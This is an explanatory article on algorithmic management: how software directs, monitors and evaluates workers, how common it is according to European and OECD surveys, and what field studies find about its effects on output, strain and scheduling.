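# Algorithmic management and the automation of managerial and office work

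## What algorithmic management is and how common it is

Algorithmic management is the use of software to fully or partly automate managers' traditional work of scheduling, assigning tasks, monitoring and evaluating work, and rewarding or punishing workers. Examples include a handheld scanner that directs a warehouse worker to the next shelf and a ride-hailing app that cuts off a driver with poor passenger ratings. The software need not involve artificial intelligence (AI). A program that assigns shifts using a few fixed rules also counts.

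Software that supervises workers affects the people whose job is to supervise them. Many of these supervisors are middle managers, who rank between executives and front-line staff. If software took over checking and scheduling, a firm might widen each manager's span of control, which is the number of people who report directly to that manager. Other software does office work itself, and so affects people who never supervised anyone. Some work in the back office, which handles administration that customers do not see, such as invoicing, payroll, claims and record keeping. Others do knowledge work, such as analysis, programming or law, which relies mainly on information and judgement.

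The term dates from 2015, when Lee and three co-authors applied it to Uber and Lyft. These companies directed large numbers of drivers with whom they had no traditional employment relationship, and their paper described human labour as "assigned, optimized, and evaluated through algorithms". Platform companies presented themselves as neutral digital infrastructure connecting two sets of entrepreneurs. According to the review essay *Algorithmic Management*, the concept helped researchers rebut this claim, because a company that uses software to allocate and evaluate work is exercising managerial authority. Researchers have since applied the term to warehouses, factories, shops and call centres, where workers have an ordinary employer and usually a human supervisor as well.

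### Direction, evaluation and discipline

An employer who hires someone for eight hours still has to turn that time into work. Labour process theory, a tradition in the sociology of work that owes a good deal to Marx, is about how employers do this. One of its standard texts is Richard Edwards's *Contested Terrain* (1979). *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) uses Edwards's typology to frame its review of research on workplace software, and most later writing on the subject uses the typology too.

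Edwards divided control into three functions. Direction specifies what a worker has to do, in what order, by when and how accurately. Evaluation reviews the work to correct mistakes and identify people who fall short. Discipline uses punishment and reward to secure cooperation, so a bonus counts as discipline just as a dismissal does. Control is "contested" because employers devise new controls, workers find ways around them, and both shape the resulting arrangement.

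Before software, employers had two main ways to exercise these functions without constant supervision by a foreman. One was technical control, which built them into machinery. The classic case is the assembly line, which brought each piece to the worker at a speed the employer had chosen, so nobody had to say what came next. Edwards wrote that "the worker became nearly as much locked in place as the machinery". Employers evaluated workers by their output, errors and time away from the station. Discipline depended on there being other people willing to take the job. Workers resisted by sabotaging machines, jointly holding back effort, and talking unobserved in bathrooms and corridors.

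Bureaucratic control, which many scholars date to the years after the Second World War, carries out the same functions through company policy. Firms direct work through job descriptions, rules, checklists and scripts. Supervisors evaluate workers by observation and judgement, helped by metrics. Workers are rewarded with promotion up a ladder of jobs, each with better pay, benefits or tasks, and written rules govern when the firm may fire someone. Workers complained of rigidity and a loss of individuality, and resisted through humour, cynicism and compliance in form only. Both types of control are simplifications, and one workplace can combine them. For example, a call centre could feed calls to its staff by machine, give them a script and promote them by grade.

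### Six mechanisms

Kellogg and colleagues argue that software performs Edwards's three functions differently from both older forms. They identify six mechanisms, two for each function.

Software directs workers by restricting what they can see or do, and by recommending an option while leaving the choice to them. To keep freelancers and clients from taking their business elsewhere, Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, showed an automatic warning in their chat when someone typed a word such as "Skype", "phone" or "email". Crisis Text Line, a non-profit that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, used machine learning (software that finds patterns in past data instead of following written rules) to recommend which messages counsellors should take first. In its data, the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict that a texter needed emergency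 aid. Moving such messages to the front of the queue helped cut the response time for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39.

Evaluation works through recording and rating. Recording, which researchers also call electronic performance monitoring, is the automatic collection of data on what workers do. At one large warehouse company, a program on handheld scanners logged small events, such as a late arrival or a search through a bin that did not hold the right item, and calculated a score from them. When a worker's score stayed below expectations, the program alerted a manager, who was supposed to redirect the worker. Rating turns such records, or other people's opinions, into a measure of the worker, which some employers use to forecast performance. One firm gave each contractor a single "kharma" score that combined ratings by managers, peers and clients with the contractor's record on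 budgets and deadlines. Contractors with higher scores got better access to further projects.

The last two mechanisms, replacing and rewarding, are ways of disciplining workers. Uber drivers with a low average passenger rating and a low acceptance rate faced immediate deactivation, which cut off their access to work and was in effect a dismissal. Other drivers took the rides. Rewards can be more work or higher pay for those who follow the system's instructions, but they can also take the form of a game. One employer ran a basketball contest for its sales staff in which a sale to a warm lead counted as a "layup" and a cold call as a "jump shot", and large screens around the office showed how the contest was going.

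Foremen kept tallies and sales managers ran contests long before algorithmic management. Kellogg and colleagues see the new systems as different in how much information they collect and how quickly they respond. Sensors, location data and the text of messages provide a more comprehensive record than a supervisor could keep, and workers get feedback during the shift, whereas a bureaucratic evaluation might come months later. The systems are also interactive, since customers, clients and workers all feed data into them. They are often opaque because firms keep their methods secret, most workers lack the technical knowledge to follow them, and even specialists may be unable to understand a machine-learning model. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, the software stored goods wherever there was room, so workers could not work out where an item was and had no means of finding it when the system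 broke down.

Kellogg and colleagues assembled the scheme from case studies, many of them about online platforms, which clearly limits it as evidence. The essay *Algorithmic Management* notes that research outside the platforms is still largely confined to warehousing, with a few studies of manufacturing and retail. The six mechanisms therefore describe what some employers have done with software. Surveys are needed to show how many employers do so, and their results depend heavily on whether they count software that only advises managers.

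### Software that only advises

Deactivation without a manager's involvement is unusual. *Algorithmic Management* summarises a 2021 classification by the sociologist Alex Wood, who distinguished three levels. In conditional systems, the software prompts a human manager to step in, as the warehouse scanner program did. High algorithmic management does not need a manager to intervene, and at the full level a manager cannot intervene. Wood placed most known examples in the conditional category and treated ride-hailing as a rare case of the high one.

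*Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, similarly distinguishes between a dashboard that displays performance figures for a manager to interpret, a tool that proposes a rota for a manager to approve, and a system that decides by itself. It concludes that most current systems in Europe are of the first two kinds. In an October 2026 survey for the European Commission, most companies said that people still make the decisions, and only 2% fully automate them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

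A definition that required full automation would thus leave almost nothing to study. A better reason to include advisory software is that its advice can determine the decision in practice. Briken and Taylor, who studied Amazon workers in Britain, found that management there "consists of executing decisions based on data analytics". A manager who receives an alert about a low score has the formal power to ignore it, but may know little else about the worker. For the worker, the difference between advice and automation is even smaller, since the scanner logs the same movements whether a manager or software uses the data.

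Broad definitions of algorithmic management include very ordinary software. The OECD brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* covers any tool that fully or partially automates a managerial task, including one that collects data on workers without processing it, so an electronic time clock would seem to qualify. A 2024 International Labour Organization report also includes general-purpose tools such as WhatsApp when they are used to control staff. The European Commission's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, from its Joint Research Centre, requires "computer-programmed procedures to coordinate labour input", with or without AI, and treats digital monitoring separately. De Micheli and colleagues list eighteen definitions from the decade after 2015. Their own mentions AI, but workers in the largest survey they rely on were asked only about "a computer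 programme".

### How common it is

Depending on the survey, algorithmic management affects a tenth of workers or is used by nine-tenths of firms. Most of the main sources date from 2024, so change over time explains little of the difference. Three of them are surveys of companies: the OECD's employer survey; ESENER, a workplace survey by the EU's agency for safety and health at work; and the October 2026 Flash Eurobarometer, the Commission survey with the 2% result. Others use surveys of workers. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, draws on the agency's 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, by Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), reports the results of the Joint Research Centre's AIM-WORK survey.

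| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD employer survey, 2024 | 6,047 mid-level managers in firms with 20 or more employees, in six countries | Firms with at least one of 15 tools to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers | 90% in the United States; 79% on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain; 40% in Japan |
| ESENER 2024, in De Micheli and colleagues | The person who knows most about health and safety in each of 41,458 workplaces with five or more employees | Workplaces with machines, systems or computers that allocate work or monitor workers | 14.5% in the EU |
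| Flash Eurobarometer, October 2026, in The Brussels Times | EU small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies | Companies that use AI or algorithmic management for any purpose | 42%; among these users, 36% for monitoring performance and productivity, 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling |
| European Working Conditions Survey 2024, in Eurofound | Employees in the EU, face to face | Employees who say a computer program does each of three things to them | 19% have their performance monitored, 18% their tasks allocated, 10% their hours determined |
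| The same survey, in De Micheli and colleagues | Workers in the EU | Workers who report any of the three | 42.3% |
| Special Eurobarometer 554, spring 2024, in De Micheli and colleagues | Workers, within a sample of about 26,000 people in the EU | Use of such tools in the respondent's workplace, for functions that also include hiring and safety | 51.3% |
| AIM-WORK, late 2024 to early 2025, in Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries, by telephone | Digital monitoring and algorithmic management, separately | 37% have their hours digitally monitored; 24% have their working time allocated automatically; about 2% experience every form of both |

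Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from whether they count employers or workers. The OECD counts a company as an adopter if it runs one scheduling program in one department, even if most of its staff never encounter the program. But the share of workers under such systems can also exceed the share of workplaces that have them, because large workplaces adopt more often than very small ones (28% against 13% in ESENER) and each employs more people.

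The two surveys of firms that ask most directly about managing workers give very different estimates of how common algorithmic management is. ESENER's figure for Germany is 16.5% and the OECD's is 78%; for Italy the figures are 7.7% and 76%. The OECD's exclusion of firms with fewer than 20 employees explains little of the gap, since ESENER's figure is only 28% even among large workplaces. The more likely cause is that the OECD asked a broader question. The OECD attributes its high totals to its definition, and its respondents went through a list of 15 uses that included tracking working time. Uses with more serious consequences are less common. In the OECD survey's four European countries, 69% of firms have a tool that instructs workers and 67% have one that monitors them, but only 35% have one that evaluates them. Across all six countries, just 14% use software to sanction poor performance.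 The United States also stands out for the number of tools firms use. More than three-quarters of managers there say that their firms provide ten or more of the 15, whereas most Japanese adopters use a single type.

Two teams drew very different totals from the working conditions survey. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts workers only if a program performs the function in question to a large or some extent. The first results on that basis, in Eurofound's *A new world of work*, were 17% for monitoring, 16% for task allocation and 10% for scheduling among all workers, including the self-employed. The slightly higher figures in the table are for employees alone. De Micheli and colleagues' figure for any of the three is 42.3%. Eurofound's three shares add up to 43%, so the two sets of results could match only if almost nobody experienced two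 functions at once, which is hard to believe because the same software often performs them together. De Micheli and colleagues probably set a lower bar for exposure. Their projection that exposure could reach 55.5% in the medium term starts from the same 42.3%, so it is doubtful for the same reason.

The Eurobarometer's 42% matches that number only by coincidence. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites it in arguing that algorithmic systems are becoming part of ordinary workplace management. But the 42% includes companies that use AI only to deal with customers, the most common application among companies using AI (47%). Of these users, 36% use AI to monitor performance and 30% use it for logistics and scheduling, or about 15% and 13% of all the companies surveyed. These shares are close to ESENER's 14.5%. The match may be partly luck,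 because "performance and productivity" can refer to things other than individual workers, but it suggests that the share of European firms that deliberately use software to manage staff is nearer one in seven than four in five.

AIM-WORK is useful mainly because it separates practices that the other surveys combine. In it, 37% of workers have their hours recorded and 24% have them set by software. The second figure is more than double Eurofound's 10% for much the same thing, which could be due to differences in wording or in method (telephone versus face-to-face interviews). The 2% who experience every form of monitoring and algorithmic management at once are the nearest equivalent in ordinary employment to Uber drivers.

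Samples that concentrate on heavily managed jobs produce higher numbers, which are a poor guide to the average workplace. *Computer in command* (2024), from the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, draws on data from over 6,000 union members in four Nordic countries. It reports that 76% of workers in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing experience at least one form of algorithmic management. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* reports that three-quarters of respondents who work remotely through online platforms described constant time tracking, and half described surveillance of their screens.

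The surveys also do not support a ranking of countries. Denmark has the highest exposure in De Micheli and colleagues' analysis of the working conditions survey, at 70.1%, but its 47% in the Special Eurobarometer is below the EU average. The Netherlands ranks second among workers in De Micheli and colleagues' analysis but close to the bottom among workplaces in ESENER.

The OECD's figures are the ones to use for how many firms own any software of this kind, though a firm needs very little to qualify. Eurofound's figures are the best guide to how many employees feel its effects: a little under one in five for monitoring, about the same for task allocation, and one in ten for working hours. These are likely to be somewhat low, since the answers date from 2024 and a further 21% of the companies in the Flash Eurobarometer said that they planned to adopt AI or algorithmic management.

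The two analyses of the working conditions survey largely agree on which employees are managed by algorithms. Finance and transport rank near the top among sectors, and agriculture and construction near the bottom. Among occupations, Eurofound finds algorithmic management most prevalent among clerical workers, technicians, and plant and machine operators, and De Micheli and colleagues also rank clerical support workers first, at 55%. Employees under algorithmic management also report more job strain, meaning that the demands of the job exceed the resources it gives them. Most early case studies covered warehouses and ride-hailing apps, but in Europe the typical person whose work a program allocates or monitors may well have a desk job.

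## Recording work: how monitoring turns activity into data

Software can rate or reward people for their work only if it has a record of that work, so most algorithmic management begins with monitoring. According to Scientific American, a 2022 New York Times investigation found that eight of the ten largest private US employers tracked individual workers' productivity, often in real time.

A raw record is of little use to a manager because one shift can produce hundreds of entries per worker, so monitoring software condenses it in stages. A device first keeps an event log, which lists each action, its time and the worker who did it. From the log the software calculates a metric, such as items picked per hour, and compares it with a baseline, which might be a target or the team's average. When the gap is large enough, the software alerts a manager or passes the result to another program. The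 employer or the software vendor chooses the metric, the baseline and how large the gap must be, and a manager who relies on the alerts will not see what those choices leave out.

### From log to alert in three workplaces

In a warehouse, a handheld scanner logs the time, the item and the shelf whenever a worker picks something. The pick rate is the number of items divided by the hours worked. Someone who picks 270 items in three hours has a rate of 90 an hour, or 90% of a target of 100. The software calculates idle time from the same log by adding up the gaps between scans that exceed some limit, say five minutes. The log doesn't record why a gap occurred, so a worker who waited behind a forklift or showed a new colleague the way has the same record as one who was looking at a phone. The pick rate also counts a box of tea bags and a crate of water the same, unless the target allows for weight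 and distance.

Changing the standard workers must meet can transform a job even when the scanner records the same data. HCAMag's *Is employee monitoring effective?* describes workers for whom a pick rate of 100% used to be a goal that the employer did not enforce. Under a new framework it became a basic requirement, and they said they could be disciplined for missing it. Workers with disappointing scores might start a shift with a coach drilling them to work faster. The effect of monitoring also depends heavily on the manager who receives the alert. Patrick Briône, in a paper for Acas, the British workplace conciliation service, points out that a good manager could use a monitoring tool to give struggling workers extra support, while a bad one could use it to get rid of the bottom 10%.

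Call centres have long logged the length of each call, but judging what the agent said used to take a person, so supervisors listened to only a sample. Speech recognition software can now transcribe every call, and a language model can grade each transcript against a scorecard, checking for instance whether the agent verified the caller's identity and answered the question. The agent's average grade becomes the metric. The system might send an alert when that grade drops below the team's average, or when a call contains a phrase that the company forbids.

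One attraction of using language models to evaluate work is their low cost. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, had people and a language model grade the same short texts. The model cost $11.67, plus a day of programming. Three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

Scoring every call also makes the average more reliable. If an agent's scores have a variance of 16 from call to call, the average of four calls has a variance of 4 and the average of sixteen has a variance of 1. One furious caller can distort a sample of four but hardly affects a month's average. Scoring more calls does not, however, correct mistakes that the grader makes every time. If the software transcribes a particular accent badly, an agent with that accent will get a low score however many calls it covers. Almog and colleagues ran into a related problem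 when they asked ChatGPT to grade a text on three criteria at once. It sometimes gave identical marks for several of them with the same justification, so they had to ask about each criterion separately. Even a perfect grader could not tell from the conversation alone whether the customer's problem came back the next day.

Office software can log a lot of activity, but little of it resembles output. Depending on the product, it records keystrokes, the program in use, screenshots, or the text and timing of messages. *Algorithms as work designers* (Parent-Rocheleau and Parker, 2021) lists newer systems that also collect browser histories, calendars, posture and signs of emotion or stress. *The Effect of Computer Monitoring on Employees’ Productivity in Telecommuting Arrangements* (Ko and Baek, 2025) studies software with a simpler metric, the hours people spend working at home, excluding time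 without work activity. Firms can compare the total with contracted hours. Such software may miss an hour of thinking, or a phone call that saves a colleague a day's work, and it can count an hour of pointless typing as work.

Remote professional work through online platforms shows how far this kind of recording can go. Eurofound and the European Labour Authority surveyed almost 4,000 people in 15 EU countries, including software developers, online teachers and people paid for very small tasks. Three-quarters reported constant time tracking, two-thirds said the platform monitored their communications, and half reported surveillance of their screens. Most worked under points systems or leaderboards.

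Eurofound sorted the respondents into four groups. The largest, at 43%, worked under what it calls comprehensive control, which combines heavy surveillance with rankings, little choice of tasks and sanctions for poor performance. Almost a third had moderate surveillance but strong competitive pressure and little choice of tasks. Another 14% chose their own work but were closely monitored while doing it, and the last 14% were subject to little control of any kind. More than half of the software developers and technology consultants were under comprehensive control, contrary to the common assumption that close monitoring suits only routine work. Eurofound suggests the likely explanation is that platforms first split professional services into small tasks that software can check. The respondents are a particular group, though, so their answers are weak evidence about salaried professionals.

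### Why firms want the data

Economists often explain the demand for monitoring with the linear incentive model of Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. The employer cannot observe a worker's effort e directly and has only a measure of output, x = e + ε, where ε is noise with variance σ² from things the worker doesn't control, such as a quiet day or a difficult customer. The worker's wage is a + bx, where a is a fixed sum and b is the worker's share of measured output.

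Effort costs the worker ½ce², where c determines how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant. One more unit of effort earns b and costs ce, so the worker stops where the two are equal, at e = b/c. A higher bonus rate therefore raises effort, but it also exposes the worker's pay to more noise. For a worker with risk aversion r, that exposure is equivalent to losing ½rb²σ², and the employer has to make up for it in fixed pay or the worker will go elsewhere.

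The best bonus rate leaves the most for the two sides together, which is output (b/c) minus the cost of effort (b²/2c) minus the cost of risk (½rb²σ²). Setting the derivative with respect to b equal to zero gives

b = 1/(1 + r c σ²)

If rc = 1 and the variance of the noise is 4, the best rate is 1/5, so the worker gets 20 cents of each extra dollar of measured output. If better monitoring cuts the variance to 1, the best rate rises to 1/2. Effort, b/c, and the joint surplus, b/2c, both become two and a half times as large. A firm hopes for this kind of gain when it goes from sampling four calls to sampling sixteen or monitoring all of them. Shops can achieve something similar by counting customers. Parent-Rocheleau and Parker describe retailers that judge sales staff on the ratio of sales to customer traffic, which removes much of the luck of working on a busy day.

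In this example, better measurement makes the worker's pay less predictable. The larger bonus outweighs the smaller noise, so the variance of pay, b²σ², rises from 0.16 to 0.25. In the model, the firm compensates the worker for the added risk and effort because the worker could otherwise leave. Employees with few other job offers have less protection. Many monitored employees have no bonus, and their incentive is the threat of a warning or dismissal.

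In 1991 Holmström and Milgrom extended the analysis to jobs with several tasks, which produced the main theoretical objection to paying for measured performance. A call-centre agent, for example, might divide effort between finishing calls quickly, which software measures exactly, and solving the caller's problem, which nobody measures. If both kinds of effort are equally tiring, any bonus for speed draws the agent away from solving problems. An employer who needs both may do best to pay a fixed salary and rely on the effort people make without a bonus, even when σ² is zero and the simple formula gives a bonus rate of 1. So measuring one task more precisely does not justify rewarding it heavily if the rest of the job stays unmeasured.

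Parent-Rocheleau and Parker found signs of this in their review of research on algorithmic management. Some workers "work for data", concentrating on monitored tasks and avoiding the others. People may also adjust to what they imagine the evaluator wants. In an experiment by Almog and colleagues, 208 online workers wrote captions for 20 images and earned a dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. Some were told that a graduate student would judge the captions and others that ChatGPT would, using the same criteria. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94). They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, which the researchers detected mainly through pasted text. Among captions of equal length, theirs were worse by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, whether people or a model graded them. These results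 suggest that replacing a human judge can change the work even when the stated criteria stay the same. However, the comparison at equal length does not show that their captions were worse overall, and a single session of about 75 minutes is not much like a job.

Software that counts hours at a keyboard also conflicts with the theory. *Conspicuous monitoring and remote work* notes that Holmström and Milgrom suggested tying pay more closely to output for people who work from home than for people in the office. Activity trackers measure input instead. The usual defence is that the output of many office jobs is expensive to measure well, so a firm that wants some check on people at home settles for measuring activity.

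### What monitoring does to output

One of the strongest results in favour of monitoring comes from *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), a study of Restaurant Guard. This program, made by the technology company NCR, searches a restaurant's till records for signs of theft by servers. In the most common scam, a customer pays for a drink, and the server moves it to the bill of another table that ordered the same drink and keeps the first customer's payment. The till logs each transfer, refund and cancelled sale under the server's name. The program adds up the suspicious ones, and during the study managers received a weekly report. NCR set the threshold for flagging transactions high to avoid false accusations. As a result, reported losses averaged only $108 a week per restaurant, well below what managers thought they were losing.

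The researchers had data on 392 restaurants in five American chains between March 2010 and February 2012. The schedule of NCR's installation team determined when each restaurant got the program, and the date had little to do with the restaurant's theft or revenue. The researchers could therefore compare restaurants that already had the program with those still waiting for it. Detected theft fell by about $24 a week, or 22%. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%, and sales of drinks, which are very profitable, rose by 10.5%. The changes in theft and revenue persisted into the third month. Almost every restaurant had the program by the end of the period, which left few for comparison, but the estimates held up when the researchers dropped the last months.

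Few managers dismissed anyone, since replacements cost time and money to train. Most seem to have let their staff know about the program, and the servers who stayed changed what they did. Pierce and colleagues explain the rise in sales as multitasking that worked in the employer's favour, since American servers live largely on tips and those who could no longer steal had a reason to sell more and serve better. However, the gain in revenue was more than a hundred times the fall in detected theft, and part of it could be money from thefts that the conservative program had never reported. Pierce and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and the published version of *Cleaning House* examines four mechanisms. The restaurants gained under either explanation, but in a job where pay already rewarded the right kind of effort.

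Monitoring raised output in trucking, and incentives seem to have contributed little. *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (Hubbard, 2003) used American census data on individual trucks to compare two kinds of on-board computer. Trip recorders stored a truck's speed, stops and hard braking until the driver returned to base, so they could reveal speeding or an unauthorised break but could not help anyone plan the day. More advanced systems also sent the truck's position to the dispatcher almost in real time and let the driver and dispatcher exchange messages.

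In 1997, trucks with the advanced systems ran 13% more loaded miles in the periods when the trucks were in use. Hubbard found little evidence that better incentives for drivers contributed. About three-quarters of the benefit was in long-distance haulage with ordinary trailers, where a dispatcher who knows the truck's position can find it a load for the return trip. The comparison is weaker than the one in restaurants because firms chose which trucks to equip, and may well have chosen those they expected to use most. Hubbard tried to limit this problem by separating how fully a truck was loaded on its trips from how often it went out.

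On average, monitoring has almost no effect on performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 independent samples and found a correlation of −0.01 between electronic monitoring and performance. The correlation was 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction, and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working slowly. These correlations are small, since 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between people. Siegel and colleagues think that laboratory experiments, such as one in which undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, understate the relationships found in real workplaces.

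Recent field research suggests that monitoring has an average effect of zero because it helps in some places and does damage in others, not because it never matters. *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 434 Upwork freelancers who were already working under surveillance software. The researchers divided the freelancers into stronger and weaker performers, then varied who had to keep the software and whether managers justified the decision by the person's performance. Surveillance had no significant effect on average. But Clark's *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success*, an article from Lyons's university, reports that output fell by about 17% in two groups that received no such justification: weaker performers who had to keep the software and stronger performers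 who were free to switch it off. The fall under both decisions suggests that the freelancers were reacting to how managers treated them as much as to the software.

Monitoring had a larger effect on another group of remote workers, the telecommuters Ko and Baek studied. After computer monitoring began, low performers' productivity rose more than that of others, but the rate at which telecommuters left the firm also rose significantly. A manager who looked only at output per remaining employee would miss the increase in departures.

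*Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a German bakery chain of 145 stores, where staff filled in checklists on matters such as when the bread left the oven and whether they had smiled at customers. In a random half of the stores, the firm removed two checklists that staff considered slow and of little value. Sales rose by 2.7%, with no increase in waste, theft or complaints from undercover shoppers. Fewer store managers left, but more unskilled workers did, perhaps because they had found the structure useful.

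Before the trial, regional managers predicted which stores would benefit. Sales rose by 5% in those stores and did not change in the others. Staff filled in the checklists themselves, so the result may not apply to a scanner that takes none of their time. But the gain does not seem to have come from the time saved, and Friebel and colleagues attribute it to greater trust and commitment. The firm later abolished one of the two checklists everywhere and brought back the other, which helped to coordinate production.

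In a 2002 experiment described by Friebel and colleagues, Nagin and three co-authors had a company vary the share of calls it checked at some of its call centres. When the company announced a higher rate, the number of suspected bad calls fell. Some agents did not respond, apparently because they thought it right to behave properly whether or not anyone checked. If that holds elsewhere, moving from scoring a sample of calls to scoring every call will catch or deter some cheats but only add surveillance for the other agents.

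### Monitoring and strain

Eurofound used its 2024 survey to examine how monitoring, automated task allocation and automated scheduling relate to employees' health, and how each combines with job strain. Of the three, monitoring had the most consistent association with poor health and well-being. Employees in strained jobs reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement if software also monitored their performance. The combined association was larger than the sum of the separate ones, though Eurofound describes the difference as small. For example, if strain alone went with 10 extra points on an exhaustion scale and monitoring alone with 2, employees with both would report more than 12 extra points.

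Automated task allocation neither worsened nor eased the consequences of strain, and automated scheduling seemed to ease them slightly, though that result was only marginally significant. A plausible reason monitoring differs from these two functions is that it discourages the short, unofficial pauses people take to get through a hard shift, because they show up as idle time. This explanation cannot be tested with Eurofound's data.

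The survey also cannot establish that monitoring causes exhaustion. Employers may choose to install monitoring software in workplaces that are already fast, closely measured and short of autonomy, where employees might be just as tired without it. Statistical controls for sector and occupation help, but two people with the same occupation can have very different workloads and managers. Respondents also report both the monitoring and their own exhaustion, and those who are worn out and resentful may be more likely to notice or mention the software.

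Workers' choices about where to work can also bias the results. In Eurofound's survey of online platform workers, 38% of those aged 50 to 65 reported screen monitoring, against 57% of those under 35. Eurofound suggests that older workers may use their experience and reputation to find platforms with less intensive control. If people who dislike monitoring avoid it or resign, as the departures in Ko and Baek's study suggest some do, the workers still being monitored will be those who tolerate it best. A survey would then understate the harm. The other biases probably overstate it, and a single round of interviews cannot show which effect is larger.

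Researchers could get closer to an answer by measuring exhaustion before and after an employer installs monitoring, with installation dates as arbitrary as those in the restaurants. The bakery trial comes nearest. RFBerlin's *When Checklists Backfire* reports that staff in stores without the two checklists rated how far management trusted them at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 in stores with them, and their own commitment at 5.1 compared with 4.8. The firm chose the stores at random, so the checklists probably caused the differences. These ratings don't measure exhaustion, though, and no comparable trial supports Eurofound's finding about strained jobs.

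## Directing work: schedules, task assignment and pace

Software also uses monitoring records to set workers' schedules, tasks and pace, the function Edwards called direction. For example, it uses a shop's till records to forecast how many customers will come next Saturday, and last month's warehouse scans to calculate how long a worker should take to find the next item.

### How software builds a schedule

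A scheduling program divides the day into blocks of time and forecasts demand in each one. Firms base much of the forecast on past sales but also use other data. *Algorithmic Management* describes two American retailers whose system, from the vendor Kronos, combined data on staff, customer traffic and the weather.

The program then calculates how many staff are needed to serve the customers. If one assistant can serve ten customers an hour, a block of time with 24 customers an hour needs 2.4 assistants, rounded up to three. Real systems also allow for unpacking deliveries and for customers who arrive in bunches.

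Finally, the program chooses shifts. The firm supplies a list of possible shifts, and the program works out how many people to put on each:

minimise Σ c_j x_j

subject to Σ a_tj x_j ≥ d_t for every block t

Here x_j is the number of people who work shift j, and it must be a non-negative whole number. The cost of one person on that shift is c_j. The term a_tj equals 1 if shift j covers block t and 0 if it doesn't, and d_t is the number of staff the shop needs in block t. The first line adds up the cost of all the shifts, and the second requires enough people in every block. The mathematician George Dantzig proposed a program of this kind in 1954 for staffing toll booths.

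Take a shop that opens from 10 to 6 and has this forecast for Saturday:

| Block | Customers per hour | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | 9 | 1 |
| 12 to 2 | 24 | 3 |
| 2 to 4 | 18 | 2 |
| 4 to 6 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose the shop offers only four-hour shifts: morning from 10 to 2, midday from 12 to 4 and afternoon from 2 to 6. All shifts cost the same, so the cheapest schedule uses the fewest people. The shop needs at least three people from 12 to 2, who must work the morning or midday shift, and at least two from 4 to 6, who must work the afternoon shift. It therefore needs at least five people, and five are enough if one works the morning, two the midday and two the afternoon. The shop then pays for 20 hours of work instead of the 16 it needs, because four people are present from 2 to 4, when two would be enough.

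If the shop also offers two-hour shifts, the program keeps one person on the morning shift and two on the afternoon shift, and brings in two more only from 12 to 2. That covers every block exactly, so the shop pays for 16 hours and its wage bill falls by 20%. The two people who would have worked the midday shift still have to travel to the shop, but they earn half as much.

Shorter blocks can reduce paid hours further. The average of 24 customers an hour between 12 and 2 might consist of 30 in the first hour and 18 in the second. With one-hour blocks, the program can schedule three people until 1 o'clock and two afterwards. One lunchtime worker then goes home after an hour, and the shop pays for 15 hours.

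Updating schedules late saves money because forecasts improve as the day approaches. For example, a shop might forecast 18 customers an hour for Saturday from 2 to 4, with a typical error of six customers two weeks ahead but only two the day before. To cover the forecast plus a typical error, the manager has to plan for 24 customers two weeks ahead, which takes three assistants, but only 20 on Friday, which takes two. Waiting saves two hours' wages, but the third assistant does not know until Friday whether there will be work on Saturday. Some firms have used on-call shifts, which workers must keep free but the firm can cancel a few hours before they start, so workers lose the pay if the shop is quiet.

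Short shifts and short notice result from the costs that the firm enters, not from a preference built into the program, and c_j usually contains little except wages. It could also include the costs of late arrivals, of replacing people who quit, and of sales lost because staff hardly know the shop. In the example, the program would go back to four-hour shifts if these costs added more than two hours' wages to each two-hour shift. Scheduling laws in some American cities have a similar effect by requiring extra pay for late changes. Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts*, argue that planning is the hardest managerial function to automate, since it involves setting the strategies and rules that algorithms follow. Choosing the costs is planning in this sense, and a store manager who receives the finished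 rota may have had no part in it.

### Unstable hours

Unpredictable hours are common in American hourly jobs. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) cites a representative 2016 survey in which 80% of hourly workers said their weekly hours fluctuated, by an average of 38% of their usual hours. Two-fifths knew their schedule a week or less in advance, and only 17% decided for themselves how many hours they worked.

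The largest body of evidence on how unstable schedules affect workers comes from the Shift Project, run by the sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett. The project recruits hourly workers at large retail and food-service firms through Facebook advertisements. *Consequences of Routine Work-Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Well-Being* (2019) analysed answers from 27,792 workers at 80 firms. About two-thirds had less than two weeks' notice of their schedule. Workers with unstable schedules reported more psychological distress, worse sleep and less happiness, and unstable schedules were more strongly associated with these outcomes than low pay was. Work-life conflict accounted for more of the association than money problems did.

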